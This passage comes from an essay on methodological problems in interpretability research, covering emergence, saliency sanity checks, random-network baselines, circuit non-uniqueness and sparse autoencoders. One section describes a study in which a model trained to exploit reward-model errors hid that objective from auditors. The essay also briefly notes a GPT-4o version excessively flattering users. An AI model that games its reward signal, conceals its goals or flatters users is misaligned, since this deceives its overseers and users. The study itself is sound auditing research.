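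This is good evidence that something changed abruptly in the network, but the change happened while a single model was training. Schaeffer and his co-authors had written about what happens as models get larger, so both findings can be true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), which also concerns training, reports that performance on its tests swung back and forth, even when measured by probabilities instead of right and wrong answers.

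For model size, the evidence remains mixed. A study by Sun and Wang (2025), described by Berti and his co-authors, examined two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 public models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Pooling so many different models could blur a jump that occurs at a different size in each family. According to the same survey, Krakauer and colleagues (2025) argue that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can show whether an ability is emergent. They consider an ability emergent only if the network has reorganised itself so that a simpler description of its workings explains the behaviour. This definition is much stricter than Wei's, and most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list remain untested against it. Less controversially, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using a continuous score where possible before claiming emergence, varying the prompts,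 and looking for changes inside the network that come before the visible jump.

### Plot the results against the effort

A team can also plot its results against the resources it has used, such as working hours, data or computing power. If results improve with more resources, a shortage of them was at least part of the problem, and the slope shows roughly how much more further progress will require. If ten times the data changed nothing, the team has more reason to suspect its question or one of its assumptions. For example, researchers use such plots to see whether larger networks are harder to fool.

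The MMLU experiment shows that a flat score can be misleading. The models' scores stayed at 25 per cent early in training, then rose with more of the same training. Someone who saw only the early scores might have concluded that a model can't learn to pass exams by predicting text. Du and colleagues saw the same flat start on mathematical word problems.

A rising line is misleading if it shows progress on a proxy task that no longer reflects progress toward the real goal. The line is also unreliable if each point comes from a single run, because another seed might have given it a different shape, as Zhao and colleagues found.

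### Try the method where the answer is known

Researchers can test their method by building a system whose workings they know and checking whether the method discovers those workings. Baherwani and colleagues trained networks on an artificial rule in which each output bit depended on whether three particular bits of a 16-bit input contained an odd or even number of ones. The rule determines which bits a network should attend to, so the researchers could compare what the network had learned with the right answer. When they pushed the network's attention towards the right bits from the start, the network learned the rule almost at once.

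If a method can't recover an answer that researchers built into an artificial system, they need a better method before they argue about the question. If the method finds the property even in a null model, a system known to lack it, a positive result elsewhere is weak evidence. If it works on the artificial system but gives conflicting answers about real networks, the question may wrongly assume that real networks have a single answer.

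The last inference is the riskiest, because real networks may just be harder to study. Success on the artificial system can also give false confidence, because the researchers may have built the system to satisfy the assumption that is in doubt. The three-bit rule, for example, guarantees that one attention pattern is correct, but Baherwani and colleagues point out that ordinary language has no single correct pattern.

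### Ask whether the data could single out an answer

Researchers can write down at least two rival answers and work out what each predicts for every kind of data they could collect. If the predictions are always the same, no amount of that data can decide between the answers. Mathematicians have proved that the predictions are always the same for some questions.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the idea with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by looking, weighing or picking them up, but a magnet separates them. In the refusal example, a probe may predict very accurately from one layer whether a model will refuse. That layer may be causing the refusals, or an earlier layer may be influencing both it and the refusals. More probing can't distinguish these explanations, so the team has to change the activations and see what the model does.

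Barez and colleagues describe a similar problem with methods that compare a model before and after extra training. A feature that seems to exist only in the later model may be new, or the network may have had it all along and now represents it along a different direction in its activations. Current methods based on sparse autoencoders and similar dictionaries can't distinguish the two.

If another kind of measurement would separate the rivals, the researchers should change their instrument instead of enlarging their sample, and if no possible measurement would, they should change the question. It is hard to know that no measurement would work, because nobody can list every possible one. For example, someone who had never seen a magnet would have concluded that the two filings were the same.

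A reassuring result can also be wrong, because it depends on assumptions about the data. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that provably recovers separate concepts from pairs of texts that differ in those concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method cannot separate them.

### Look for new predictions

The seventh test applies Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating programmes to the changes researchers make to a theory when a prediction fails. The test is whether each change led to new predictions that came true or only rescued the theory. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, uses the term "content-decreasing (linguistic) reinterpretation" for a change that merely redescribes the awkward result so that it no longer counts against the theory. A series of such changes suggests that researchers are protecting a faulty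 idea.

The argument over emergence illustrates both kinds of move. The hypothesis that the scoring method had produced the jumps led to a new prediction. Small models that had scored zero would get some answers right on a longer test, and they did. If a defender of emergence had replied that any ability whose jump disappears under another metric was never truly emergent, that would have saved the claim that emergent abilities jump, but only by making it true by definition.

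The test is hard to apply while a programme is still running. Lakatos thought that scientists could work out at once, by logic, whether a theory makes new predictions, but that they might need an indefinite time to find out whether those predictions are true. When nineteenth-century astronomers saw Uranus stray from its predicted path, they proposed an unseen planet and found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory, they proposed another unseen planet, but it didn't exist. Einstein's theory eventually explained the orbit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos thought that astronomers had been right to keep Newton's theory in the meantime. Paul Feyerabend called this methodology "anarchism in disguise", because it has no rule for when scientists must give up a degenerating programme. The objection is fair, but a team can still learn something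 from noticing that its last five changes led to no new predictions.

### Combining the results

The tests will often give conflicting results, which a team can weigh using Bayes' rule. For each result, the team estimates how probable it would be if the stall were conceptual and how probable if it were empirical, and divides the first number by the second. It then multiplies its initial odds that the stall is conceptual by all these ratios. Suppose a team starts with even odds and gets four results. All the numbers below are invented.

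| Result | Probability if conceptual | Probability if empirical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues name different deciding results | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| The finding vanishes under a second definition | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Ten times the data brings no improvement | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| The method fails where the answer is known | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 |

The product is 3 × 2 × 2 × 1/3 = 4, so the odds are 4 to 1 that the stall is conceptual, a probability of 80 per cent.

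This calculation assumes that the results are independent once we know the cause of the stall, but they usually aren't. For instance, a short test with exact-match scoring could produce both the second and the third result in a purely empirical stall. The score would stay at zero while the data grew, and a finer metric would then reveal steady progress. If the second result makes the third just as likely in an empirical stall as in a conceptual one, the third adds no evidence, so its ratio should be 1 and the odds drop to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The same people also judge several of the tests, so a team that is sure of its concepts may make the same mistake in each.

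The calculation also assumes that the stall has exactly one of the two causes. If a weak method and a confused question both contribute, the method's failure on a known system is no evidence that the question is sound. I would not trust a figure like 80 per cent, but the table can still help a team choose its next test by showing which results would change the team's mind.

### Two common misreadings

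People often argue about definitions when the problem is a lack of data. This happened in part of the dispute over emergence. Some researchers thought the sudden jumps in performance as models grew were real, others blamed the metrics, and researchers proposed new definitions of emergence. But they usually had only one training run for each model size, so they could not see how much results varied between runs of the same size.

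Training a large model dozens of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues found a cheaper approximation. They made 80 copies of a language model with half a billion parameters, reset the last layers of each at random, and trained each copy further on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mixture, some copies scored close to zero on MMLU because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The others scored 25 per cent or more. A model three times as large reached that level consistently. These results could only have come from training the models, not from defining emergence more carefully.

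The opposite mistake is to take a rising benchmark score as a sign that the question is sound. In the same experiment, a model could score 25 per cent by guessing, so a rise from zero to 25 per cent shows that it has learned to give its answer in the right form, not that it has gained any knowledge.

*Rigor in AI* gives the more troubling example of research that tries to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Such a project can have a large dataset, correct statistics and accuracy that rises every year, but it still rests on the assumption that people's looks reveal their character, which other disciplines discredited long ago. The accuracy might rise because the program gets better at telling police photographs from other portraits by their lighting. To find out, the researchers would first have to decide what result could show that the program relies on the faces and not on how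 they were photographed.

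## Why do interpretability methods find explanations in untrained networks?

Several popular interpretability methods produce explanations of untrained neural networks that look much like the ones they give for trained networks. An untrained network's weights are random numbers and it has learned nothing, so a method for revealing what networks learn should find nothing in it. The cause could be careless experiments, which better controls would fix, or researchers may not have settled what an explanation of a network is supposed to tell them.

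### Saliency maps and the edge detector

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for a label such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. In one test they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps each time. A map that stays the same throughout cannot depend on the weights. In another test they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. These networks could only guess on new images. If their maps match those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps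 cannot depend on how images and labels are related.

Plain gradient maps changed when layers were randomized, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, produced almost the same maps however many layers were random. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training. People who judged the maps by eye had found them convincing because an outline of a bird looks like a good reason for answering "bird".

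Some other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the bird in the photograph was still recognisable in their maps after many layers had been randomised. But the maps no longer matched the original map in which pixels counted for or against the answer.

The test itself has a weakness, because its result depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each trained network, and its maps for a random network looked different. With a single object, a good map and a bad one may highlight the same thing. Poor experimental control caused this part of the problem, and better test images were enough to expose it.

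### Readable features in random language models

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check on sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually ask a language model to describe what each item in an autoencoder's dictionary responds to. The language model then sees passages with some words marked and judges from the description whether the marks are in the right places. Its success rate is the item's interpretability score.

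The team trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of public language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. As a control, they fed a trained model new random noise in place of each word, even when a word repeated. The control scored close to chance. Random copies of the smallest model scored fairly low, but those of the largest scored about as well as the trained original.

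In one untrained copy, for example, an item responded to the word "trainers" in passages about tennis lessons, medical simulators and Asics shoes. The language model described it partly as a noun for people who train others. A reader who saw only this description might think the network had a concept of coaching, when the item responded only to the word.

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words each item responded to. This number grew in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained models had items that responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions. The autoencoders had therefore found something in the trained models that was missing from the random ones, but this difference did not show up in the average score. Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

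They even accept that the autoencoder may be right about the random networks. A random network still passes on which word it has read, and the item does respond to "trainers". The explanation is correct as a description of when part of a network is active, but wrong as a description of what the network has learned. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that a good score shows that a description predicts when an item is active, but not that the network uses the item for anything.

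### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the people's emotions. The scanner had recorded activity in so many places that some matched by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first released in December 2025, deliberately repeats the mistake with a randomly initialized copy of BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for internal quantities that correlated with whether the sentence was positive. Several passed the usual significance test, which about one in twenty comparisons passes by chance. A standard correction for multiple comparisons removes such cases, but it helps less with linear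 probes, which predicted sentiment from the random network better than chance.

One proposed remedy is to compare a trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. Researchers run their method on the trained network and on *B* random ones, then count how many random networks (*k*) score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1). If none of 100 random networks scores as well, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

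When the team applied this test to BERT, every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish any of them from the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed. A third experiment tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Pythia's embeddings, the numbers that represent each word at the input, explained about 45 per cent of the variance. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

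BERT's other layers can still carry information about nouns and verbs, because much of that information is in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison measures only what training has added, so it is the right control only for claims about the effects of training. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that language researchers had already encountered this problem in 2018 and 2019, when many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. They responded with better baselines and simpler probes, and did not need a theory of explanation first.

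### A microprocessor under the scanner

Researchers can also test their methods on a system that people understand completely. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did this for neuroscience in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). As *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020) recounts, they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors that ran early home computers and games consoles. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. When they analysed it with popular methods from brain research, the results looked strikingly like published findings about brains, but none of the methods revealed how the chip works.

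For example, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. Such a transistor performs some small step, perhaps in adding two numbers, that this game happens to need, so it would be a mistake to call it the Donkey Kong transistor.

In this case the researchers knew what a good explanation would look like, because engineers already explain the chip in terms of registers, adders and a clock. The researchers' methods were too weak to find that explanation. A method that fails on the chip might still work on a neural network, because people designed the chip in separate parts, while nobody designed the network's insides.

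### The dispute over attention

Attention weights set how much a model draws on each word. *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019), by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, argued against reading them as shares of importance, although they are positive and add up to one for any sentence. In many text classifiers, the weights agreed only weakly with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changes when a word is removed. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different weights that gave nearly the same output. Suppose a classifier calls a film review negative and puts most of its weight on "waste". If it gives the same verdict with most of the weight on "was", the original weights seem a poor explanation.

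*Attention Is Not Not Explanation*, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter's reply from the same year, partly addressed experimental design. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one text at a time and left the rest of the classifier alone, although training had fitted all its parts to one another. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole classifiers to make the same predictions with different attention weights. These weights were less useful than the ordinary ones when put into a simpler model. On some of the datasets, classifiers also did about as well with equal weights on every word, so attention could explain little there.

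The rest of the reply was about the meaning of "explanation". If different weights give the same output, the original weights fail as an explanation only if an explanation must be unique. Someone who wants a plausible reason for the output can accept several. A faithful account of the computation requires more than plausibility, but it may not have to be unique either.

Chalmers's method of banning the disputed word works well here. Without the word "explanation", both sides could agree that very different weights often give the same output and that the learned weights still carry useful information. They could continue to disagree about how easily a classifier could have learned the alternative weights, which is a factual question. But the titles contradict each other mainly because the two teams had different standards for what counts as an explanation.

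### Eighty-five circuits for one small task

Interventions can also support many different explanations, although many researchers hoped to avoid such disputes by intervening, since an intervention can show what a part of the network does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied a network small enough to check every circuit, meaning every part that might do the job alone. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

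They found 85 circuits that always gave the right output. When they read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, they found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two possible algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

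Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. So some of the extra explanations seem to come from spare capacity, and a language model that has to do thousands of things might have less spare capacity. But a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

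*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reduces the problem to a network with two internal nodes, A and B. Each copies the input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Researchers commonly test a circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking the output.

| Nodes in the circuit | Output for X = 1 | Output for X = 0 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
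| A and B (the whole network) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, A alone does as well as B alone or both together. Choosing the smallest circuit does not help, because A and B are the same size. But if the researchers also set the nodes by hand, as in the last two columns, only the circuit with both nodes matches the whole network. These interventions remove the ambiguity in this example, but nobody knows in advance which ones would do so in a large network.

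Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they describe different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. That is too strict for the example, where "A is enough" and "B is enough" are both true. They conflict only if each is meant as the only explanation. Either circuit can be used to predict the output, much as physicists choose between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which make the same predictions. But someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour has to know about both, because the network will still produce it if only A is removed.

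### Maps that do the network's work

Causal abstraction is a stricter standard. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a mapping between aspects of the model's activations and the algorithm's intermediate values. Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". The next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm would store whether the giver was named first or second, then output the other name. To test whether the model implements this algorithm, the researcher takes the stored value from a sentence in which the giver was named first and inserts it while the model processes the mango sentence. If the model then answers "Kristi", as the algorithm would, the swap has worked. The share of swaps that work is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

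Researchers mostly use linear maps, though the definition does not require them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activations that would lead to it. It also assumes that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. These assumptions are fairly mild for language models.

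The result holds because a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm itself if the layer keeps all the information about the input. The map can identify the input sentence and calculate the algorithm's intermediate value. After a swap, it can produce whatever activations make the rest of the network give the desired output. The researcher then attributes the map's computation to the network.

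The theorem covers only networks that can do the task, but in the experiments a flexible map also fitted language models with random weights, which could not do the task with the two names at all. The fit was 100 per cent accurate on examples that the team had not used to train the map. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, but the most flexible map fitted it almost perfectly from the start. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained.

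The result is limited because a map may exist even if no one can learn it from a reasonable amount of data. Also, on another task, comparing pairs of inputs, even the flexible map did no better than about 50 per cent for one of three algorithms, probably because it was still too small.

In 1988, Hilary Putnam similarly argued that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract computer, if we can freely choose which physical states count as which computational states. Chalmers replied that a real implementation must also behave correctly in situations that did not arise. Causal abstraction includes a similar requirement, since swaps create such situations, but Sutter and colleagues show that this requirement rules out too little when the map is unrestricted.

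Returning to linear maps would restore the difference between trained and random networks, but this relies on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Choosing the most flexible map that still fails on random networks is a sensible control, but it would not show that the trained network computes with the values the map extracts. This difficulty is conceptual, because researchers have not agreed on what distinguishes carrying out an algorithm from merely holding the information it needs.

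### Undefined aims and ambiguous names

"Mechanistic" is also ambiguous. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of "mechanistic interpretability". In the narrow technical sense, it means finding the causal mechanisms that lead from a network's input to its output. In the broad technical sense, it covers any research that looks inside a model. Some people use it for the work of a particular community with roots in AI safety, and others for interpretability as a whole. Chris Olah, who coined the term, wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which many researchers had come to distrust. A probe that predicts a sentence's tense from a layer's activations is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one. Showing that probes succeed on random networks is therefore not yet an argument against causal methods, even if both are called mechanistic.

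In a July 2026 position paper, *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues tried to measure how often researchers define what they are looking for. They used a language model to answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers from three large machine-learning conferences. According to the model's answers, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method and 11 per cent formally defined any aim of explanation. These percentages are rough, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own on 22 out of 25 in a spot check. A paper can also be clear about its aim without formally defining it.

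They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they had trouble knowing how to check an explanation's quality. Eight had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were. Yet 26 found the methods at least moderately helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer. Respondents may also have found explanations helpful because they were plausible, but the maps that resembled an edge detector's output were plausible too.

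### Would better statistics be enough?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they allow, and how they score a wrong answer. An explanation *e* then has an average error

L(*e*) = E[D(true answer to *q*, answer to *q* according to *e*)],

where D is the score for a wrong answer and the average runs over the chosen questions *q*. The best explanation is the one with the lowest error. If several are equally good, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one. As long as some explanation answers every question perfectly, more questions can only shorten the list of perfect ones, as happened with nodes A and B.

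This proposal would have prevented much of the trouble, because Jain, Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter would have had to say at the outset what attention weights were supposed to predict. It amounts to an explication, in Carnap's sense, of the word "explains". It does not specify which questions to choose. The paper grants that no choice is correct for every purpose, and that researchers could choose questions that favour the explanation they already like. But they would have to report their choice, so readers could object to it.

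Méloux and colleagues' results show how hard it is, even for six neurons, to get evidence that singles out one algorithm as the one a network really runs. Researchers who believe there is such an algorithm also need that evidence, though they may feel that accepting this proposal means giving up the search for that algorithm.

### Planted answers

Another reply is to build models with hidden properties that the experimenters know. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. For example, it learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate did not belong. Four teams who did not know about this goal then investigated the model. The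 three that had its weights and training data discovered the goal, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

In the auditing game, unlike in the research on circuits, the experimenters know the answer in advance. The game also avoids the argument about definitions, because a team either finds the goal or doesn't. But the experimenters know only the goal, not the mechanism behind it, and a team could find the invented documents by searching the training data without explaining a single activation. A goal that researchers plant with documents may also be easier to find than one that develops by accident. Adding a model with no hidden goal would show how often teams report one anyway.

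### Progress without a definition

The field may also not need an agreed definition. Engineers built successful neural networks long before anyone had a good theory of them, and interpretability might develop the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues think this unlikely, because the engineers could tell from their networks' accuracy whether a new method was better, while explanation research has no such measure.

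This objection is strong against methods that people judge by how convincing the results look, but weaker where an explanation leads to something measurable. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives several examples. In one, the discovery of induction heads (parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns) helped researchers design better models of another type. Potts wants the field to remain "creative, chaotic", but with more deep theory alongside the experiments.

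Potts is less confident about safety. In 2025, people noticed from its behaviour that a version of GPT-4o was flattering users excessively. As far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed this by changing the model's training and instructions, without analysing its circuits or activations. An engineer can test whether an explanation leads to a better model by building that model, but an auditor checking a model for a hidden goal usually has no comparable test. What the explanation is supposed to establish therefore matters much more to the auditor.

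## Was the search for a network's basic units blocked by engineering or by a wrong assumption?

To explain how a neural network works, researchers first have to decide which of its parts to describe. Neurons are the obvious candidates, since anyone with access to the network can read off what each one computes.

Around 2020, many researchers came to think neurons were the wrong basic units and began to look for better ones. By 2023, Anthropic thought the main remaining difficulty was engineering. In 2026, several groups went back to neurons and found them much easier to understand than most of the field had believed. The search may therefore have gone wrong because of a false assumption about neurons that no amount of engineering would have exposed.

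### Neurons with several jobs

Most language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Each layer includes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons in dispute.

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, one neuron responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) contrasts a neuron that responds only to French with one that responds to six unrelated phrases. When a polysemantic neuron is active, a researcher can't tell from that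 alone what the network has detected.

### More concepts than neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. The activations of *n* neurons define a point in *n*-dimensional space. That space has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles.

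For example, a network with two neurons could represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). To read how strongly a concept is present, the network multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in the concept's direction, adds the results and treats a negative total as zero.

| Concepts present | Activations of the two neurons | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
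|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5, −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Two neurons can represent all three concepts without error as long as only one concept is present at a time. When A and B occur together, they interfere, and each appears at half its true strength. The scheme is therefore useful only if the concepts are sparse, meaning each is absent most of the time. It also makes the neurons look polysemantic, since the first one reacts to all three concepts. Bricken and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with toy models, which showed that training can produce this kind of superposition when the concepts are sparse in the data.

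If real networks work like this, someone who studies single neurons is looking along the wrong axes and has to recover the directions first.

### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover them. The items in its dictionary are directions **d**, and it approximates the activations **x** by adding them up, each multiplied by a strength *f* that is never negative:

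**x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Here **b** is a constant. Training adjusts the dictionary, and the small network that calculates the strengths, to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the total strength of the active items, which drives most of the strengths to zero. Some later versions limit the number of active items directly. The objective includes nothing about how the network uses its activations or whether a person can make sense of the items.

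Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion sets of activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 items. One item responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this item was active, and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. When the team removed the item's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic. No single neuron did the same job, and the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer with a different random seed yielded a very similar item. The team chose its showcase items because they were easy to check, but this is still good evidence that the autoencoder had found a direction the model used.

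Another finding in the same paper deserved more attention. The team trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. A simple example shows why. A model has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training will therefore favour the neuron with two triggers.

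Bricken and colleagues took this as a reason to stop trying to build networks whose neurons each respond to one thing, and to analyze ordinary networks after training instead. But it also meant that a neuron that responds to several things was weak evidence for superposition, since such neurons also appear in networks without superposition.

### "Engineering rather than science"

When Anthropic announced *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, it wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models seemed, for the first time, to be "engineering rather than science". This implies that the question is well framed and that the remaining difficulty is the size of the models. If so, bigger dictionaries should have given a more complete inventory of a model's parts, and that inventory should have been useful.

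The paper itself was more cautious and took no position on whether a network really consists of such features or whether they are only a convenient description. The team also lacked a definition of success, which better engineering does not supply. They had looked for a measure of whether an autoencoder was working and found nothing satisfactory, so they judged by several signs at once, including whether the items looked interpretable.

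At first the engineering went well. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that by July 2024 the company had a dictionary of 13 million features for a version of Claude, some of which stood for particular neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and Chris Olah reckoned that at least a hundred times as many features were still to be found. He thought the rarest, like dark matter in astronomy, might stay out of reach without a breakthrough.

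The reconstructions were poor as well. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's version of them usually made the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires replacements at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed that this seemed true, but replied that people didn't know how to evaluate an autoencoder's quality and that a flawed one might still be useful.

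Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that they had lowered the approximation error at a given level of sparsity without knowing what a lower error meant. Zero error would have been wonderful but was unattainable, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be good enough for a given use. They felt that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* they had learned little about whether the method could produce readable activations at all.

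They learned more from downstream tasks, where success does not depend on the autoencoder's own scores. They predicted that a classifier built from a few readable items would work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. It mostly did no better. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a model. The team still found them useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

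A defender of the 2023 diagnosis can blame all these failures on dictionaries that were too small or inaccurate. But the team also admitted that it did not know how to interpret the error. This is harder to blame on the dictionaries, because a better autoencoder would only have made the error smaller, and it is what one would expect if the question itself was part of the problem.

### What is a feature?

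Some of that trouble comes from the word "feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use the word both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content.

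The number of contents a network represents need not equal the number of vehicles, the units or directions that carry them. Three light switches can signal eight different messages. Similarly, a network with one neuron for French and one for questions can represent French questions without a separate unit for them. Claude's knowledge of a coffee shop shows that the network represents that content somehow, but not that it has a separate direction for the coffee shop that a larger dictionary would find. Olah's estimate may therefore be wrong to infer the number of vehicles from the number of contents.

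Olah found another ambiguity in Anthropic's writing. An earlier definition of the "linear representation hypothesis" combined two claims, that each feature is a single direction and that features combine by addition and scale with intensity. The second claim can be true without the first. If a model represents times of the week as points on a curve, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, it has as many directions as there are moments in a week. Nobody can say how many features that is without first deciding what counts as a feature.

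Autoencoders do not establish how many basic units a network has either. Williams and colleagues describe feature splitting, in which the experimenter's choices determine whether a method finds a few broad features or many narrow ones, and there is no principled basis for preferring either result. Bricken and colleagues saw a small case of this with Arabic, where their main feature did not respond to the prefix "al-", the definite article, but a different Arabic feature did.

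The objective itself favors such results. Suppose a network stores "Arabic" and "definite article" along two perpendicular directions, each present with strength 1. A dictionary with one item for each incurs a penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. If it has room for a third item pointing halfway between the two directions, that item alone can reproduce the same activations with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty from 2 to about 1.41 in the same units. Training will tend to add the combined item if the combination is common enough, even if the network handles the two properties separately.

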